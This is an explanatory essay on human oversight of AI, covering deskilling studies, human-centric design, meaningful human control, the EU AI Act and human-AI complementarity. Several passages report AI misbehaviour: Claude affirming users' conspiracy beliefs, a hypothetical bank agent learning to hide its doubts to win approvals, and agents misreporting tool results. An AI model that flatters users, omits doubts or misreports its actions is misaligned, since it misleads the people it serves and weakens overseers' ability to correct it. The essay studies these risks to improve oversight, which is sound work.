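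| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who expects a box to appear around each polyp may search less widely, and that habit could fade after the doctor stops using AI. If this explanation is right, the Polish study found short-term dependence rather than a lasting loss of skill.

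The Norwegian trial is reassuring but not conclusive, partly because it wasn't randomised either. For the experienced doctors, the result is still consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

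Even temporary dependence would be a problem for oversight. If the bank's scoring system fails one morning, the clerk has to judge loans that day, with whatever habits they have picked up from working with it. They won't have had a year away from the system to recover.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. Researchers have studied this in randomised experiments, where chance decides who gets AI, so differences in ability between the groups are less likely to explain the result.

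In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half of them had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The people with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they learned less. They averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. Programmers would need the same skill to check an AI system's code.

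Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
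| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Those who used the assistant to understand the library did about as well as the people without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked follow-up questions may have been keener learners who would have scored well anyway.

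*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some used an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the rest solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

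In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This skewed the comparison because it removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could copy enough answers to stay in. The second experiment instead based exclusions on a test taken before the AI appeared. AI still harmed performance, but the gap shrank to about a third of its original size, at 71 per cent with AI against 77 per cent without. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

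The effect was also concentrated among people who used AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, so the people who wanted answers don't seem to have been worse at fractions to begin with. They may have cared less, since everyone received the same pay however many problems they solved.

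In both studies, people took the test within minutes of using AI. The results therefore show what people had failed to learn, or wouldn't bother to do, that day, but not that anyone permanently lost an ability.

AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised the scores people later got without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

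The learners in these trials decided how to use the AI, so the trials can't show whether a better-designed assistant would help. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in a randomised trial with high school students. Liu and colleagues report that in that trial, students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed to guide them like a tutor partly prevented this harm. There is a hint of something similar in medicine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later performed better at their own colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors and used existing records.

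### Advice about people's own lives

The studies described so far concern competence. Authenticity is harder to study because researchers can't easily observe a person's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for three risks: that the user might come to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to Claude, or let Claude decide or write something that should have expressed the user's own values.

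Severe risks were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude told people they were right to believe that others were conspiring against them, or wrote out messages, word for word, for them to send to a partner.

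These ratings measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted a false belief in about 0.05 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in about 0.02 per cent. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me", which is very close to the alienation in Christman's test.

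The true rates could be higher, because people who regret something may never tell Claude about it. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". There was also no comparison group. People also get advice to leave their partners from friends and horoscopes, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe what these users would have done without Claude.

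Perhaps the most important finding comes from a separate sample of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had come to believe something false. Ratings were clearly lower only where people showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. Users therefore give lower ratings when they notice that a conversation has harmed them, but can rate it favorably when they don't notice the harm.

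### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these findings in the thesis that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and they think extended use of AI weakens all three. They accept that people need to oversee AI agents, but argue that developers currently build agents in ways that make people worse at it.

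They also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem grow:

1. A tired overseer approves the agent's actions without examining them.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes and uses them to train the agent.
3. The agent learns to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
4. These give the overseer less reason to look closely, so the next approvals are worth even less.

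Suppose clerks approve 85 per cent of the bank agent's payment requests when it mentions two doubts about the applicant, and 97 per cent when it leaves them out. An agent that is trained on approvals will learn to leave out the doubts, even if the payments are identical and nobody at the bank or the supplier wanted it to.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility but have not measured it. The thumbs-up ratings for Claude support part of it, since they show that users' approval doesn't always go with good judgement. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. When they picked the answers it scored highest, the rate of harmful deference did not change much. So an AI system's behaviour doesn't have to directly reflect users' short-term approval, although this preference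 model did little to reduce harmful deference either. Developers also increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which would weaken this loop but also leave human overseers with less influence.

One objection is that the effects are modest and will shrink as people adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and people must authorise each step while following its plan as it unfolds. They add that users already report losing focus, that a study of brain activity found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

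The first of these replies is the best, and the permission-prompt experiment supports it. The brain study is weak evidence for a lasting effect, because it was small and a person's brain may well do less while a machine does the work. We don't yet know whether people can keep up.

The objection is right about the size of the known effects on skill. The harm shrank when Liu and colleagues improved their experiment, the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss, and people who asked for explanations mostly did fine. The slogan about overseers combines two claims. It is fairly well supported that people pay little attention to a long series of approvals, but much less certain that they lose the underlying skill.

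People are already adapting how they supervise AI agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as Wu and colleagues note, so they seem to be replacing step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), some developers had one agent check another's work over several rounds before reviewing it themselves. They said agents and humans catch different kinds of errors.

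This adaptation may give people better control than clicking through hundreds of prompts, but only if they can judge the plan and the finished work. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Twenty of the 21 had been programming for at least eight years, so they had learned to judge code before agents could write it for them. Someone who starts now and lets an agent do the work may never learn to judge it, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues include regular practice without AI among their remedies.

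## What does human-centric AI require of designers and overseers?

Testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment were formally in charge but refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Human-centric AI therefore has to mean more than asking a person to approve what a machine does. Designers have to show people something they can judge, early enough for their judgement to affect the result, and organisations have to keep checking that it does affect the result. Researchers have proposed sensible ways to do this but have tested few of them on AI agents. European law will require effective oversight but leaves largely open how to tell whether it works.

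### Can automation and human control both be high?

In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. On such a scale, a designer can add automation only by taking control away from people. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both.

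One of his examples is a device that gives painkillers to patients after surgery. He sketches four versions:

| Design | Automation | Patient's control |
|---|---|---|
| A drip delivers a fixed amount | Low | Low |
| A machine chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors | High | Low |
| The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes | Low | High |
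| The patient squeezes a trigger, and a machine works out a safe dose from data about the patient and the illness | High | High |

Body sensors can't measure how much pain someone feels, so a machine that chooses doses on its own lacks the most important fact. In the last design, the patient supplies that fact and the machine does the pharmacology, while hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps for failures. A phone camera divides the work in a similar way. It sets the focus and exposure, but the user sees the picture before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user can correct it by touching the friend's face on the screen.

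In both cases, people decide what they want and the machine works out how to provide it. The patient with the smart pump has less say over the exact dose than the patient with the simple trigger, but probably more over whether the pain stops safely. Whether that counts as more control depends on what we measure, and Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures for both axes. His examples refute the idea that automation always reduces people's control, but they don't show that designers usually succeed in combining automation with control, so step 1 of the autonomy argument could still be true as a general tendency.

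Shneiderman doesn't want every system to be high on both axes. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, so its makers must rely on careful design, testing and monitoring. People who play the piano usually want to do it themselves. He also warns against excess in either direction. The designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed it couldn't fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots got no training in how to override it. On the other hand, jet pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor detects that the plane is on the ground, and few would want that restriction removed.

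It is less clear that the framework fits agents that choose their own steps. The camera works well because users can preview the result and retake the picture if they don't like it. Shneiderman's design principles generalise this by calling for a screen that continuously shows whatever matters, a visible response to each action, and steps that are quick, small and reversible. Suppose the clerk tells the bank's agent to sort out a customer's arrears, and it takes 40 steps, including sending the customer a letter and transferring money between accounts. Like the photographer, the clerk has stated an aim, but the clerk can't preview the result or unsend the letter.

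Mitchell and colleagues describe further problems. An agent often consists of several models that plan, act and evaluate, and important information can get lost between them before anyone sees an output. Agents sometimes try to use tools that don't exist or misreport what a real tool returned. When an agent changes its plan, people may have no practical way to find out why.

Designers can make some of this work more like taking a photo. The agent could prepare all 40 steps as a draft, show the clerk the account before and after, and change nothing until the clerk agrees. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call batch review. It suits work that an agent can do in draft, such as editing files or rescheduling payments, but not a negotiation with the customer, where each step depends on the last reply and the bank can't easily withdraw an offer. Shneiderman's claim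 seems right for agents whose work people can preview and undo, but doubtful for agents that deal directly with the outside world.

Advocates of human-centric AI also disagree about what an agent is. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, as long as people lead and keep the final authority. Xu's view depends mostly on that condition, but the clerk already has final authority over the 40 steps and can't do much with it.

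### Meaningful human control

The related idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases such as an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the phrase into two conditions, called tracking and tracing, which it adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

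Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore requires that the system answer correctly and that it would still have done so if the facts had been different.

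The bank's reason for refusing people is that they are unlikely to repay. To test whether its scoring system follows that reason, staff could take a refused application, change only the postcode and run it again. If the system now approves the loan, even though the applicant's finances are the same, it was probably tracking something else.

The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. That person need not be at the controls at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Uber could not have satisfied the tracing condition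 just by declaring the safety driver responsible. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a realistic chance to act.

By these conditions, a fast and independent system could be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop, and having a clerk approve every action might not be enough to establish such control. This usefully separates control from approval, but the conditions don't protect everyone's autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. It may also track the reasons of someone other than its operator, such as a designer or a legislator. The bank's system could satisfy both conditions and leave the applicant as powerless as before. Their account is mainly about who is responsible, so anyone who uses it to defend autonomy must also specify whose reasons should count.

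The account also leaves open how much the responsible person must understand. Kozlovski notes that knowing how the system usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. The bank's suppliers could probably meet the lower standard but not the higher one. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

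Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons don't always favour a single choice. Suppose a bank can afford one more loan and has two applicants, one with a safer record and one whose business would employ six people. If the bank's reasons don't settle which is better, the system will still rank one above the other, but that ranking won't track any human reason. Doctors seem to have noticed something similar. The full title of *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, includes the complaint "the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road". A design that showed both applicants as defensible choices would leave the decision with the bank.

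More capable systems may also make the two conditions harder to meet together. An agent that adapts to new circumstances can track people's reasons better than one that follows fixed rules. But in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) argue that if the agent adapts without human involvement, the people responsible for it would probably lose the understanding that tracing requires. They propose that people and the AI system review such changes together, that a human give the final agreement, and that the system log the reasoning. This would help preserve understanding, but waiting for each review would slow the agent's adaptation.

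### How a hospital might design one decision

These conditions don't specify what a designer should put on the screen. Buijsman et al. and Mitchell et al. make more concrete proposals, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 breast scans a day, and the hospital has bought an AI system that detects possible tumours.

The hospital must first decide what job to give the system. Buijsman and colleagues advise against designs in which people mainly catch rare errors, such as having the AI mark each scan and the radiologist correct its mistakes, because people pay less attention in that role. They cite a study in which consultants solved problems 23 per cent less well when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. They prefer to give people a complete task of their own, as in a Swedish study they describe, where one radiologist and one AI system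 read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient went on to further testing. This saved a good deal of work and found more cancers.

A radiologist and an AI find more cancers together if their mistakes are independent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and each reader finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy women. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same cancer 4 per cent of the time, so together they find 9.6 of the 10 on average, but they also raise about 97 false alarms, compared with 50 for a single reader. A radiologist who tends to copy the AI's answer would find far fewer of the cancers the AI missed.

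If the hospital wants the radiologist to look again whenever their reading differs from the AI's, the radiologist should record a view before seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it as a guard against anchoring. The record also lets the hospital check later whether its radiologists change their minds for the better.

The radiologist needs to know when to doubt the system. Buijsman and colleagues suggest two kinds of failure signal. The system could warn that a scan looks unlike those in its training data, as it might if the patient had an unusual implant. It could also show information that the AI didn't use, such as a note that the patient had surgery last year and that the suspicious shape may be a scar. Existing software can detect unusual inputs. Buijsman and colleagues expect such warnings to help people judge when to rely on AI, but acknowledge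 that evidence for this is still lacking.

For serious steps, Mitchell and colleagues recommend action gating, in which the system can't proceed until a person explicitly verifies the action. The radiologist might have to do this before ordering a biopsy or overruling a suspicion of cancer. The screen could show alternatives, such as a repeat scan in six months, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. It could also ask what evidence would change the radiologist's mind. Such questions probably work only if they are rare, since a radiologist who saw one on every scan would soon type the same answer each time.

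The hospital also needs to know whether the radiologist is still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, for example by showing the radiologist an old scan that turned out to contain a tumour, with an AI reading of "clear". If the radiologist misses too many of these, the hospital can arrange a break, a different task or retraining. But the hospital would need months of results to distinguish an inattentive radiologist from an unlucky one. With one planted error a day, a radiologist who caught 12 in a month of 20 working days would have a measured rate of 60 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

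Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and having them regularly practise without AI. Buijsman and colleagues compare such practice to the training that pilots must repeat to keep their skills, and think it matters most for people who are still learning. Nobody yet knows how well such training works for people who use AI, but the evidence on beginners makes it a reasonable precaution. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the AI's output or have targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

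Buijsman and colleagues also want to protect people's values through what they call positive friction, which means deliberately interrupting the smooth use of a system so that people notice what they are doing and ask whether they agree with it. Once a quarter, the radiologist might review a set of old cases to see whether they have become more inclined to order biopsies since the AI arrived. Such a change could be an improvement, but the review would let the radiologist choose whether to endorse or resist it.

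### What the measures cost

Suppose a radiologist takes one minute to check a scan the AI has marked and two minutes to read one unaided. Checking 100 marked scans takes 100 minutes. Reading all 100 unaided first takes 200, and if 10 need another three minutes because the readings differ, the total is 230 minutes, not counting planted cases or practice days. A hospital that bought the system to save its radiologists' time would lose that saving. The Swedish arrangement avoids this problem because the saving comes from replacing the second radiologist, while the remaining one works as before. Dividing the work well may therefore be the measure that takes the least extra time and has the most direct evidence.

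There is also early evidence, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, that people prefer systems that don't reduce overreliance. A supplier whose product makes users stop and think could lose customers to competitors, even if its product leads to better decisions. User satisfaction is a poor guide here, as it was when people gave good ratings to conversations in which Claude had misled them.

Mitchell and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could use the data to judge staff. Monitoring can also defeat its purpose. If the hospital expects radiologists to disagree with the AI in 5 per cent of cases, some will disagree that often whether or not the AI is wrong.

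### From guidelines to law

Since friction costs money and users dislike it, suppliers may not add much of it unless required to. In Europe the relevant rules grew out of guidelines that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The group called for human-centric AI and put "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements. It recognised that a person can't usefully intervene in every decision, so its guidelines also allow for people to monitor a system as it runs and to decide when and whether to use it.

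The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI part of its stated purpose. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
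- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Another article requires the organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The clerk who couldn't overrule the bank's score would not have qualified as its overseer. The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them.

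Article 14 is weak because it lists abilities but says little about how to test for them. It doesn't mention planted errors, practice without AI or recording one's own view before seeing the AI's. A bank might claim to comply by adding a stop button and a training video about automation bias. If regulators and courts insist on evidence, they could come to interpret the word "effectively" as requiring more than that. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be. McClune expects many companies to rehire former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them, and cites a report that contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

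None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The bank therefore has another year to prepare, and the maker of the hospital's scan reader has longer. The delay gives companies time to find out which kinds of oversight work, but reduces the pressure to do so.

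In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets rules for the models themselves. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, machine independence and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the bank's agent lacked permission to access an account it needed, it would have to stop and report this, even if it could get in another way.

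Article 14 covers whether a person can intervene, while Microsoft's draft covers whether the model gives way when they do. A stop button works only if both conditions are met. But the draft would not help the clerk notice that something was wrong, and it is a company's own promise, which Microsoft could weaken without anyone's consent. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

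### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules like Article 14 can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of them required.

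An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp each one. Giving reviewers real discretion has problems too. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Article 14 relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't solve the problem, because the bias persists even after people have been trained and explicitly told to check the system.

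Green also claims that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green objects that if the score changes no sentences, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the court's reassurance is empty. This objection is a little too quick, since a score could properly influence a sentence without determining it. But Green is right that the court relied on judges being able to limit that influence, and there is evidence that people often can't tell when an algorithm has changed how they decide.

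Oversight can also shift blame from the people who supply or choose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called it "sloppy" investigative work, though he had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give them that system. If the bank's agent made a disastrous payment, the clerk who approved it could be blamed in the same way, and responsibility would be traced to the wrong person.

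Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the humans or ban all algorithms. Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify a system before using it:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, should be ruled out however accurate the system is.
2. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency shows by experiment that they can. Developers would test it with members of the public first and then with the professionals who will use it.
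3. The agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it.
4. After approval, the agency keeps monitoring how staff use the system.

How much the algorithm may do depends on its reliability and on how much individual judgement the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could largely handle a decision that follows fixed rules, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. People should remain in charge of decisions that need judgement, and the agency should add an algorithm only if tests show that people decide better with it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

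The demand for experiments is the best part of this proposal. An organisation that got results like Anthropic's could not honestly present approval prompts as its main safeguard. Keeping such evidence up to date would be harder, because suppliers now replace their models several times a year and the results for one version may not hold for the next. Planted errors could help, since they test the people and the system together for as long as both are in use.

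Most defenders of Article 14 could accept much of this, because the Act also bans some uses and requires suppliers to manage risks and test for accuracy. The main disagreement is over who has to prove that oversight works. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to assume that its overseers can't do the job until it has evidence that they can, and the people affected would have a say before the system made its first decision. Green designed this for governments, and a bank's customers have no comparable vote on the software it uses. A financial regulator could still require the bank to show how many bad refusals its clerks catch.

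## Can people and AI complement each other when the AI is better?

When a bank's clerks review decisions by a loan-scoring system, a regulator who asks how many bad refusals they catch should also ask how many good decisions they overrule. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 80 per cent of loan decisions right, the system alone gets 90 per cent, and the clerk with the system's advice gets 86 per cent. The advice helps the clerk, but the bank would get more decisions right by using the system alone. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which here would require more than 90 per cent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "human augmentation" for the lesser achievement of doing better than the person alone.

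People and AI can still complement each other when the AI is better, but this gets harder as the AI improves, and most arrangements researchers have tested don't achieve it. This weakens the case for giving people the final say over every decision more than it weakens the case for letting them choose the goals those decisions serve.

### When a human reviewer helps

Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After the review, the share of right answers is

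a(1 − f) + c(1 − a).

This is higher than a only if

c(1 − a) > f·a.

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds. Suppose the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 applications and a clerk corrects half of its 100 errors. The clerk improves the results only by wrongly overturning fewer than 50 of the 900 correct decisions, so f has to stay below 5.6 per cent. If the AI is right about 990, a clerk who still corrects half of its errors fixes only 5, and f has to stay below about 0.5 per cent. A clerk who wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct decisions would give the first system 32 more correct decisions and the second about 15 fewer.

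The clerk also probably won't keep correcting half of the errors, because those that remain are likely to be harder to spot and people may look less carefully when the AI is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. With c that low and an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, f would have to stay below 0.14 per cent.

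The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as wrongly overturning a good decision, the left side becomes 20 times larger. With a = 0.99 and c = 0.5, the reviewer can then overturn up to 10 per cent of good decisions and still help. This is a reason to have a person check very large payments, even if the same person would do more harm than good by checking small ones.

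### Why different mistakes matter more than equal skill

Whether a reviewer can correct the AI depends much more on which cases the reviewer gets right than on how many. If a bank's AI is right about 900 of 1,000 applications, a clerk who is right about the same 900 can't correct any of its errors. A clerk who is right about only 600 could correct all 100 errors if those 600 included them, but the bank would need to know when to listen to the clerk, because always doing so would lower its accuracy to 60 per cent.

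Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how far people's mistakes differ from an AI's in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether a model had lied or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the AI model Sonnet 65.3 per cent. The panel alone was right on 12.7 per cent of the items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

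The two models' mistakes also overlapped more with each other than with people's. A person of ordinary skill may therefore give a better second opinion than another AI. But Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which AI did badly, so people can probably help less on other tasks.

A system can learn which cases to pass to a person. The simplest method is to pass on every case where the AI's confidence is below a threshold. A better method uses past cases with records of the AI's answer, the person's answer and the truth. Engineers use these records to train one program to predict when the AI will be right and another to predict when the person will be. Each new case then goes to the AI or the person, whichever is more likely to be right.

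Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants have salaries and 200 have seasonal incomes. The AI decides 95 per cent of the salaried cases correctly and 70 per cent of the seasonal ones, while the clerk decides 85 per cent and 80 per cent correctly. The AI alone gets 900 decisions right and the clerk alone gets 840. If the clerk handles only the seasonal applicants and the AI handles the rest, together they get 920 right. They complement each other even though the clerk is less accurate overall and handles only a fifth of the cases, but this lasts only until the AI becomes better than the clerk at seasonal cases too.

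This approach has worked in medicine. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Medicine*, trained a system to decide when to rely on an AI's reading of a breast scan and when to leave it to the clinicians. On past British scans, it produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual pair of human readers without missing more cancers. The hospital could find out later who had cancer, but to train such a system, the bank would have to lend to some applicants it would otherwise reject and see who repaid.

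Results on harder judgements are disappointing. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each in hindsight, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of their items, and the AI's confidence didn't indicate which ones, because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

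Help from an AI can make people's judgement less useful as a check on it. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the panels were right on only 20.6 per cent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7 per cent without help. The panels improved on the items Sonnet got right. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the change, but it fits Xu and colleagues' finding that people with AI help mostly gained by adopting its correct suggestions and seldom by catching its mistakes. A bank that looked only at its clerks' overall accuracy would see little change or even an improvement.

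### What experiments have found on average

The best-known evidence predates most current AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

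One pair of experiments in their data used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

To add 17 points on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. On the review task, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, and if it is right, people lose the ability to supervise an AI at about the point when they most need it.

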